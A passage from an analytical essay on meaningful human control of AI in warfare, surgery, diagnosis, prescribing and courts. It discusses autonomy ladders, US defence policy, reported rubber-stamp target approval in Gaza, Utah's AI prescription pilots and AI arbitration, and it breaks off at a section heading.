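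The US and China, the two leading military powers in AI, have also discussed human control directly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

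Even if Bessent's account is accurate, a human could be "involved" at every level of the weapons ladder, since a human still sets the goals at L5. An earlier commitment was narrower and more useful because it reserved a specific decision for people, as a primary obligation should. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in its account of the meeting.

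### Directive 3000.09

The US defence department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and setting. It added that human judgement requires a broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

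This puts the human in what the Dutch advisers called the wider loop, so the phrase reserves less for humans than "meaningful human control" does as Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term.

The directive is much more specific about supporting obligations. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and test them again after significant changes. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. Training must teach them what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and the services must review that training periodically.

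The directive's approval rules depend partly on how a weapon is used. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks need no special approval, provided they attack objects and not people. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them. The directive therefore does not ban a weapon that selects human targets at L5, but a few officials decide whether to build and field one. The deputy secretary of defence can waive their review in cases of urgent military need.

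Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the 2012 version would do much to secure meaningful human control if countries used it as a standard for their own reviews. They also saw its weakness, since a weapon that fails review today may pass after a policy change.

### Anthropic and the defence department

In early 2026, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on the use of its Claude models than the US government did. The defence department was using the models under a contract that restricted their use, and it wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI models are not reliable enough to power such weapons. He did not argue that the weapons are wrong in principle, so his objection is a fail-safe argument that would no longer apply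 if the models improved enough.

The department replied that the law, not a private company, should determine how the armed forces use what they buy. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The department's reply is partly right, because voters can't remove a chief executive and an officer should not have to consult a supplier's terms during an attack. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when no treaty forbids autonomous weapons and the department can waive its own directive. A contract can set a stricter limit only while the army has no other supplier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Anthropic's restriction also covered only fully autonomous weapons, so it would not have prevented officers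 from approving targets that Claude had helped to find.

### Approving targets at speed

The best-documented case of such approval is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and that, at its peak, it marked about 37,000 as suspects. After checking a sample of several hundred by hand and finding the system right about 90% of the time, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name.

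One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, a week's work for five people. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take more than 12,000 hours. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

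Checking that the target was a man could catch very few of Lavender's errors. According to the officers, the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The check would reveal that a woman now had the phone, but not that a man was a police officer or merely shared a militant's name.

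The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that its databases are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and their testimony can't establish how many strikes followed such a brief check. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent verification while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each review took and what the officer looked at would help to show how often this happened, which is a good reason to require them.

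If the officers' account is right, the practice did not meet the requirement of meaningful human control, even though a person formally approved each target, which is L3. One could even describe it as L2, since the software suggested names and officers decided which to pursue. The officer had neither the time nor the information to catch an error, and could hardly claim to have considered the person he was approving for death. Blaming him alone for the result would also be unfair, because others had set the pace and decided the sample was good enough. Such a check serves only the last of the purposes of control that Davidovic distinguishes, which is to maintain trust in the institution.

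Lavender is harder for the proposed rules to cover than an autonomous weapon would be. Neither the Geneva definition nor the ICRC's ban would cover these strikes, because people ordered them and carried them out. Amoroso and Tamburrini's treaty would be better suited to such cases, since it covers all weapon systems and sets requirements for training and design at every level of control, but its drafters would have to specify that software which only proposes targets is part of the weapon system. Otherwise a state could avoid the treaty by having a person approve the software's targets.

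### The military case for fewer controls

Soldiers who want fewer controls usually argue that human approval is too slow. A ship's crew can't approve each interception when dozens of missiles arrive together. This is true, and it supports an exception for defence against objects, which Amoroso and Tamburrini, the ICRC and the American directive all allow. These soldiers also argue that an army whose officers approve every shot may lose to one whose weapons fire without approval. That reasoning would also justify removing human approval from attacks on people if an enemy did so first. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a benefit in the delay. If attacks can proceed only as fast as people can follow them, two sides' weapons are less likely to react to each other and start a war that nobody chose.

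Jamming is a stronger argument. In Ukraine, both sides disrupt the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last seconds of a flight, so a rule that requires a working link would make many drones useless. Engineers have responded with software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails. This software is less of a problem for human control if the pilot has already picked out a particular vehicle, because the drone then only has to follow it. The ICRC does not regard locking on to a target defined in advance as enough to make a weapon autonomous.

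The difficult case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target and then searches for one by itself. A commander might accept this over a column of tanks far from any village if she had limited the area and time of the search. She would be relying on those limits to replace a human's choice of target, as Wood recommends, and she could defend that decision if only tanks were within reach. Over a town, the same drone should return or destroy itself. An army that builds in this response loses some attacks to jamming, and its enemy will know that jamming can stop them.

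## How is the requirement applied in medicine?

Medicine can leave more of the work to machines than warfare can, without giving up the decisions that matter most, because patients have usually consented to the procedure and the surgeon supervising the robot wants it to help them. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive the surgeon's duties from two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (not doing harm), but they analyse the robot much as they analyse a weapon. The control a person must keep depends on the task, the part of the body where the robot works, and the robot's abilities, such as learning.

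### The surgical ladder

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots and asked that treating physicians keep significant control. The surgeon's role shrinks as the levels rise, and at the highest level she would have no control during the procedure.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows commands, perhaps scaling down movements or filtering out tremor | Every decision and movement |
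| L1 | Constrains or corrects the surgeon's movements | The power to override a correction |
| L2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon designates | The choice of task, supervision and the power to intervene |
| L3 | Generates strategies for carrying out a task | The choice or approval of a strategy, and supervision |
| L4 | Performs a whole procedure | Supervision |
| L5 | Performs a whole procedure without supervision | Nothing during the procedure |

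An L1 robot might block an instrument from entering a region that the surgical plan marks as off limits. This protects the patient if the surgeon's hand slips, but the surgeon may have a good reason to enter, for example if a tumour has spread further than the scan showed. She must therefore be able to override the block. Designers have to make the override quick to use but hard to trigger by accident, perhaps by giving it a separate pedal.

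At L2 the surgeon takes her hands off the controls, checks the robot's work at intervals and steps in if something goes wrong. At L3 she also has to judge the robot's proposed strategies, so she needs to understand the reasons for each, compare them and decide in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect this to become harder if robots stop learning from operations that people planned and start learning from their own. A surgeon can recognise a strategy that resembles what her colleagues do, but she may struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar one is an improvement or a mistake.

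The surgical levels don't correspond to the levels with the same numbers on the weapons ladder. A robot at surgical L2 acts unless a human vetoes it, as a weapon does at L4, yet Amoroso and Tamburrini don't treat it as an exception that needs international agreement. The difference seems justified, because the surgeon has already chosen the patient, the operation and the task. She is more like an officer who has picked out a line of tanks and lets the missiles divide the targets among themselves.

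### Bone and bowel

A surgical robot's level alone doesn't determine how closely a person must watch it, as two robots at surgical L2 show. ROBODOC mills bone for hip and knee replacements, following a plan the surgical team made before the operation. Bone is rigid, so the team can measure it accurately and predict what the robot will meet. STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, stitches together pieces of intestine. In experiments on pig tissue, it did better than expert surgeons on several measures of suturing, but soft tissue is harder to predict because it stretches and moves with the patient's breathing and blood flow.

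Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2021, when hospitals already used ROBODOC routinely but STAR was still a research prototype. They attribute this gap largely to the difference in the robots' surroundings, and conclude that supervising STAR takes more vigilance. The surgeon has to check more often and assess more each time, because the robot is adapting to the movement and may be doing so badly.

One could put the requirement in terms of time. A surgeon who checks a robot every ten seconds can reliably prevent serious damage only if an error takes longer than ten seconds, plus her reaction time, to cause it. Before letting a surgeon supervise a task, a hospital could estimate how long an error would take to do serious damage, and it should expect that time to be much shorter for bowel than for bone. If the time is too short for anyone to intervene, the robot needs a way to pause by itself,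 or the surgeon should keep her hands on the controls.

### Newer robots and cleared robots

Surgical robots have since learned to perform longer sequences of steps on soft tissue. *SRT-H* (2025), by Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, describes a robot that learned from demonstrations how to clip and cut the duct and artery that attach the gallbladder, a part of the operation that takes 17 steps. One component chooses the next step and describes it in ordinary language, and another turns those words into movements. The robot completed the sequence on all eight gallbladders in the test without human help.

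Language is promising for human control because a supervising surgeon can read what the robot is about to do, and people can correct it by speaking to it. But the robot announces its next step without explaining why it chose it, so a surgeon at L3 gets only part of what they need.

The gallbladders also came from dead pigs, so there was no bleeding or breathing motion, the conditions that make supervising STAR difficult. Eight successes are too few to establish safety, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20.

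Regulators have mostly cleared much simpler machines. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, and placed 86% of them at level 1 of a scale similar to Yang's. Only 6% were at level 3, the highest that any reached. So in most operating theatres at that time, it mattered more whether a surgeon could override a robot's correction than whether she understood its strategy.

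### Training before, blame after

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, a surgeon's duties determine what she has to learn before an operation. If she will supervise a robot that sutures, her training should cover how to recognise its errors as they develop and how to take over halfway through a stitch. It should also prepare her to trust her own judgement when the robot's behaviour contradicts it. Practising the operation by hand would not teach her all of this.

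When an operation goes wrong, the same duties help to decide whether the surgeon is to blame. She may be responsible if she neglected them and fulfilling them might have averted the harm. Suppose a robot mills too much bone while she is answering a message. If the cutter had visibly left its planned path, she could have stopped it, and she is probably to blame. If the plan itself was wrong because of a software fault that nobody in the theatre could have seen, watching would not have prevented the injury, so her carelessness did not cause it.

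If the surgeon can show that she did everything required of her, Amoroso and Tamburrini say that the blame may move to someone else. They are right to say only "possibly", because the engineers may have been careful too. A hospital or manufacturer can still compensate the patient, and for an honest accident this may be all that justice requires. An investigator needs a recording of what the robot did, what it displayed and when the surgeon intervened to tell whether the surgeon, the engineers or nobody was at fault, so the designers' duty to keep records protects the surgeon as well as the patient.

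### A machine that diagnoses better

In diagnosis, the case for letting the machine decide is stronger, because AI has outperformed doctors at a central part of their work. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

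Letting doctors use reference materials in 2026 answered an objection to an earlier version of the research. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, while the 21 doctors in that comparison correctly diagnosed about 20%. Those doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out. The AI had a large lead in both comparisons. Reference materials may explain much of the doctors' better score in 2026, although the cases and the doctors could also have differed.

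This is good evidence that AI can choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and then draw the right conclusion. It also weakens a common argument for human doctors, that AI does well only when someone has already gathered the relevant facts. A generalist who ignores such a system on a puzzling case is probably giving her patient worse care.

This is weaker evidence for removing the doctor. A simulated patient doesn't forget a medicine, hide how much he drinks or look much sicker than his answers suggest. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, and each has a diagnosis to find, whereas many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. The journal's hardest cases would also usually go to specialists, so a generalist's score doesn't measure how well the health service as a whole would diagnose them.

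The results also compare the AI alone with doctors alone, but the fail-safe argument depends on how they perform together. An AI that is right on 80% of emergency cases leaves one in five for a reviewer to correct. By the earlier formula, a doctor who fixed 40% of those errors would improve the results as long as she overturned fewer than 10% of the correct diagnoses. It is uncertain whether doctors who correctly diagnose only 47% of such cases themselves could meet that standard, since people often miss errors even after training.

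More fundamentally, even a perfect diagnosis doesn't settle how a patient should be treated. Two people of 85 with the same cancer may reasonably make different choices, one accepting months of chemotherapy for a chance of a longer life and the other preferring to spend those months at home. The simulated cases score the AI against a correct answer, so they can't test this part of a doctor's work.

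### Laws that keep a clinician in the decision

Some US states have reserved particular medical decisions for people. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. Insurers may still let software approve requests. This is a sensible use of limited review time, because a patient whose scan is approved has little need for a second opinion.

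Reserving denials for doctors doesn't guarantee that a doctor considers each one. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a sorting program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if it is accurate, the doctors had the same role as the person at the fire button, and a rule that required only a doctor's signature would not have helped the patients.

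California's law partly addresses this by requiring the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law therefore reserves the review for a human and also sets a standard for how it is done. Inspectors could hardly measure independence directly, but they could start by checking how long the director spends on each file and what share of recommendations the director overturns.

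A 2025 Illinois law lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supporting work in psychological therapy, but forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The ban applies even to a program that gets better results than therapists do. The law fits best with the view that some care has to come from a person. If legislators had been worried only about today's unreliable chatbots, they would have had reason to include a test that a better program could pass.

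### Renewing prescriptions without prior approval

Utah, by contrast, has a state office that can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The AI checks a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the treatment is working. It can renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't change a dose, start a new treatment or handle controlled substances. It passes complicated or inconsistent cases to a physician.

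Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each one afterwards. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later slowed the first phase by requiring each group of medicines to have its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

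The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), since a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the immediate danger, but it hardly met the board's objection, because the early phases are meant to test whether the state can do without that approval.

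The board's principle describes what a refill should involve, but Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the human decision they replace. As with soldiers, comparing the AI with actual practice is a fairer test of safety than comparing it with the ideal, though poor human care is also a reason to improve that care.

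The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. This second review can only raise the rate of agreement, because the second physician apparently didn't check the renewals the first had approved.

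For every 1,000 requests, these figures imply 720 recommended renewals, of which about 22 satisfied neither physician. A later sample of 5% to 10% would include only one or two of those 22, after the patient had received the medicine. Most of the 22 may have been harmless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

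Agreement between physicians and the AI is a questionable test for deciding whether to reduce review. Physicians who approve recommendations without checking them will agree with nearly all of them, so automation bias would produce the high agreement rates that allow the state to remove the physicians. Utah could guard against this by testing whether its reviewers catch known errors, as employers should. It has started an independent review, which is a step in that direction.

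Utah's treatment of responsibility is less satisfactory. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner behind the order. Yet under the agreement, the state will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to discipline a doctor for a decision she never saw, but without that possibility her name does little to make anyone answerable for it. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover its own liability. The state could do better by naming the physicians who write the AI's protocol and holding them professionally responsible for it, since they decide what it says.

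Nolla Health's pilot, which began in autumn 2026, lets AI start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults whose acne is not severe, choosing only from treatment pathways approved in advance. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

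Utah applies closer scrutiny to starting a treatment than to renewing one. But Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. Mistakenly renewing either could do far more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream. Refusing to renew them can also be dangerous, because a patient who stops suddenly may have a stroke. Utah's stated principle is to be more cautious when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. Applied consistently, this principle would work as a bridge rule for medicine, and it would require a physician's approval for some renewals long after the AI could prescribe acne cream alone. The state has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

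The pilots' legal position is also uncertain. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law allows only human physicians to prescribe. For now, the pilots seem to depend partly on federal officials choosing not to act.

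### What a patient may ask for

Unlike most people affected by an AI system, patients hold a primary function themselves. A competent adult can refuse an operation however strongly her surgeon and the surgeon's robot recommend it. Her consent also sets a limit in advance. If she agreed to have her gallbladder removed and the robot proposes removing part of her liver as well, the surgeon can't approve this like any other strategy and, except in an emergency, must stop and ask the patient.

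A patient needs an explanation to consent, but not necessarily of how the AI reached its recommendation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments, such as lithium, because trials showed that they worked, before anyone knew how. On this view, a patient can reasonably accept an accurate system that nobody can fully explain. She still needs to know what it recommends, how often it is wrong for people like her, what the alternatives are and what happens if she does nothing. A clinician who can't see why the AI recommended surgery may be able to tell her all this. The AI may be able to tell her too, though a person is better placed to notice that she hasn't understood.

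Many patients also want a person to decide. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use care from a machine than from a human, largely because they thought a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision or when the researchers described its care as personalised. So some of the demand for a human is a demand for individual attention, which better machines could provide.

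Others would want a human even if the machine attended to every detail of their case, and patients shouldn't have to prove that a doctor would be more accurate before they can see one. Doctronic's patients may request a physician at any point without giving a reason. This is a good rule, but it doesn't help much if no physician is available. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who can get her blood pressure tablets from the AI today or see a doctor in six weeks will probably choose the AI, whatever she thinks of it. A state that justifies these systems by patients' choices therefore has to pay for enough doctors that patients can choose to see one.

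Patients can't demand the best possible outcome from a doctor or a machine, but they can fairly expect a hospital not to withhold a tool that is clearly better. If AI keeps its lead on real patients, doctors will have to consult it on difficult diagnoses, and patients who insist on a human alone should know what they are giving up. Patients have the strongest claim to a human decision when they can't decide for themselves or when their interests conflict with someone else's. For example, if two unconscious patients need a hospital's only intensive care bed, neither can refuse or choose, and the family of the one who doesn't get it can reasonably expect a person to have made the decision and to explain it to them.

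## How is the requirement applied in courts?

Judges decide between people whose interests conflict, and the losing side expects someone to have heard its case and to explain the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini apply all three human roles to courts, though they accept that AI might make judging more impartial and uniform. The judge corrects a system's mistakes about what the law means or what happened, and can face a civil claim or disciplinary proceedings over a harmful decision. The judge also ensures that decisions about a person's freedom, welfare or property recognisably come from a moral agent. They suggest that this last role could express a fundamental right of access to human justice.

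The human roles change a little in court, where a litigant can often appeal a decision, because a soldier has no chance to contest an attack before it hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore connect the fail-safe role with the right to a fair trial, where the parties may contest a machine's decision and have a human revise it. Unlike their scheme for weapons, this gives some control to the people a system affects. Accountability also works differently, since many legal systems protect judges from being sued for honest mistakes. A judge therefore answers for a decision mainly by giving reasons that a higher court can reject.

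### The judicial ladder

Amoroso and Tamburrini's ladder for courts has four levels.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supports the judge's work | Carries out the activity |
| L1 | Suggests a course of action | Decides whether to approve it, and must justify any departure from it |
| L2 | Issues a binding decision | Checks the decision only if a party concerned asks |
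| L3 | Issues a binding and final decision | Nothing |

On the weapons ladder a supervisor can veto an attack, but at judicial L2 the person affected has to start the review.

The bridge rules for courts again depend on what the system does, how it does it, and where, which here means the area of law. Routine tasks, such as those concerning the admissibility of evidence, are the best candidates for L1 or L2. Decisions that affect fundamental rights, such as personal freedom or family relationships, need L0 or at most L1. Using a technique that makes the system harder to predict, such as deep learning, is a strong reason to move towards L0. L3 is in principle incompatible with meaningful human control.

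At L1, judges must justify departing from the program's proposal but not following it. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, a particular risk for a judge with 40 files to finish. Under CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, judges need not specifically justify departing from an AI's proposal and may opt out of receiving suggestions. This seems right, and the parties lose little, because a judge normally has to give reasons for the judgment anyway. The ladder doesn't include this arrangement, in which a program drafts a decision and the judge can ignore the draft without explanation.

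### A payment order and a custody dispute

Suppose a builders' merchant asks a court to order a customer to pay €800 for an unpaid electronic invoice. A program checks that the claim is complete and the figures match. This task, the small sum and the program's fixed rules all support L2, so the program could issue the order and a judge would look at it only if the customer objected. German courts have used computers to process payment orders in roughly this way for decades. The court doesn't examine whether the debt exists, and the debtor has two weeks to object.

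L2 protects people only if they react. Someone who owes nothing may be in hospital when the letter arrives, or may not understand it. If a court issued 50,000 orders a year, one in 100 was for a debt that didn't exist, and half of those recipients failed to object, 250 people would be ordered to pay money they didn't owe. Having a judge sign every order unread wouldn't help them, but a clearer letter, a simple way to object and a human check on a sample of uncontested orders probably would.

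If the court replaced the fixed rules with a language model, the technique would favour L0, while the task and the area of law would still favour L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't specify how to weigh these factors. CEPEJ recommends payment orders as pilot projects for generative AI, with a human approving every output. Approving every output is sensible for a model that interprets a customer's letters but hardly necessary for a program that compares two numbers.

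In the second case, separated parents each want their six-year-old daughter to live with them. Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude L2 for family relationships because L2 would let a machine make the decision, even if only provisionally. Their reason is especially strong here. If the girl spends eight months with her father while her mother waits for a review, she will settle into a school there, and the judge who hears the case may be reluctant to move her again.

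L1 is also hard to defend, because a program's recommendation that the girl live with her father could influence the judge on a question that may have no single right answer. CEPEJ requires full human judging in matters that involve minors and limits generative AI to technical support, which amounts to L0. The program might put the documents in date order or find earlier cases. But a summary of 600 pages that leaves out a teacher's note about a bruise could change the outcome, so the judge has to read the important documents herself. The court also should not treat the admissibility of evidence as routine in this case, because excluding a recording of the child could determine where she lives.

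### Rights that a party may waive

Amoroso and Tamburrini allow one exception to their objection to L3. A machine may make a final and binding decision about "disposable rights", which are rights that their holder is free to give up, if everyone concerned gives informed consent. The merchant's claim to €800 is disposable because he could forgive the debt. The exception doesn't cover the custody case, because the parents can't waive the girl's interests.

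This exception is hard to reconcile with the same chapter's claim that no machine should ever be entrusted with a primary function. If deciding a legal dispute is a primary function, that claim seems to rule out L3 even when both sides want it.

One solution is to reserve for people the choice to use the machine. Two neighbours who settle a dispute about an €800 fence by tossing a coin are still responsible for the result, and the same could be true if they chose a program. But this leaves nobody in the fail-safe role. The neighbours have accepted the risk of errors, but if the program misreads €800 as €80,000 and its decision is final, nobody can correct the error.

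The exception therefore fits the claim only if the reserved function exists to protect the parties and they may give up that protection. This would explain why there is no similar exception for weapons, whose targets haven't consented.

This works only if consent is real. A tenant who accepts a machine's final decision through a clause buried in a standard lease has hardly chosen it. Under a 2013 EU directive, a consumer's agreement to use out-of-court dispute resolution does not bind her if she made it before the dispute arose and it would deprive her of the right to go to court. Anyone asked to accept L3 should have the same protection and should know how often the system is wrong in cases like theirs.

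Arbitration is the obvious place for the exception, because parties who choose it have already agreed to do without a judge. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases, according to an earlier announcement (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

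The system summarises the evidence and arguments, the parties comment on the summaries, and the system then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft's reasoning and revises the outcome if necessary, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* adds that both parties must opt in, and that the human arbitrator signs the award and remains responsible for it.

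The parties' review of the summaries is a good safeguard because they know the facts and have a strong motive to find omissions, which a tired reviewer may lack. But they comment before the draft exists, so the human arbitrator has to catch any mistakes in the draft's reasoning. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, reports projected savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost. If much of this comes from the arbitrator's hours, the arbitrator may have little time to disagree with the draft. The association could make the arbitrators' review more credible by publishing how often they change a draft and by testing them with drafts that contain known errors.

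The service therefore stops well short of L3, even though the parties are businesses arguing about money. Legal caution may be one reason. French law, for example, allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators in domestic cases. Elsewhere, a losing party could ask a court to set aside an award that no human had made. Arbitrators' own guidance also opposes full delegation. For example, a 2024 framework from the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center, listed in Eperoto's *Generative AI Guidelines*, includes a rule of non-delegation.

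### Could machine judging freeze the law?

Judges sometimes change the law as society changes. For example, many courts once presumed that young children belonged with their mothers after a divorce, but later abandoned the presumption. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a machine would have kept it. A machine can have what they call "performative" autonomy, which means it learns a rule from past cases and applies it uniformly to new ones. It lacks "reflective" autonomy, the ability to revise the rule in response to changing beliefs and moral judgements. Widespread machine judging would therefore make decisions more consistent but cause case law to stagnate.

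They made this argument in 2021 and expected it to hold for a long time. It now needs revision, because AI no longer seems limited to repeating the rules it finds in past decisions. A current language model can list the objections to a precedent, describe how other countries have changed their law and draft a judgment that departs from the old rule. It is less certain whether a model would choose the right case for a departure without being asked.

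Case law could still freeze because of how judges use AI. The CJEU's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026), which the EU's Court of Justice adopted for its own work, warns that over-reliance on AI may freeze the development of case law and favour certain legal cultures. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 200 judges hear similar cases, and each independently has a 2% chance of departing from an outdated rule. The chance that at least one departs is

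1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If all the judges receive drafts that follow the rule, and each judge's chance of departing from it falls to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them departs from it is only about 18%. A party could still ask a higher court to change the rule, but that court would have fewer dissenting judgments to learn from.

Using the same model everywhere could also make the law change too easily. After an update, thousands of drafts might begin to favour a different rule even though no party had argued for it and no judge had explained why. The stronger argument is therefore about who has the authority to change the law. CEPEJ holds that people must decide whether laws comply with the constitution, even if AI becomes able to do so, because such questions affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. This reason still applies if models improve, but it is relevant to few ordinary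 disputes about invoices.

### What European rules require

The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter includes a principle called "under user control", which, according to the Council's summary, rules out a "prescriptive approach". Amoroso and Tamburrini take this to mean that AI decisions should not be treated as binding and final. According to CEPEJ's presentation note (2018), a judge should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result because of the particular case. But the note also says that users should be told whether a proposed solution is binding, and that they have a right to go to court. This seems to leave room for L2.

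CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines are stricter about generative AI. Its output may never bind a judge, and courts should prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions, which excludes both L2 and L3. Courts should also use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, which is probably too strict to follow. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its answer, so this requirement, read literally, would rule out most of the generative AI that the guidelines are meant to help courts use.

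In a CEPEJ survey in October 2025, 46% of 33 respondents confirmed that courts in their country used generative AI. They mostly mentioned summarising documents and other editorial support, and nobody mentioned estimating legal outcomes. Of those who confirmed its use, 74% referred to standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, although the guidelines prefer tools built for courts.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. It treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution the same way, so a European version of the AI arbitrator could fall into this class. The Act's preamble says that final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself prohibit anything. The Act's list of banned practices does not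 mention machine judges. Riva Crugnola (2026), writing in an Italian legal journal, argues that one can still derive a "reserve of humanity" in judging from the Act as a whole.

### Italy's two answers

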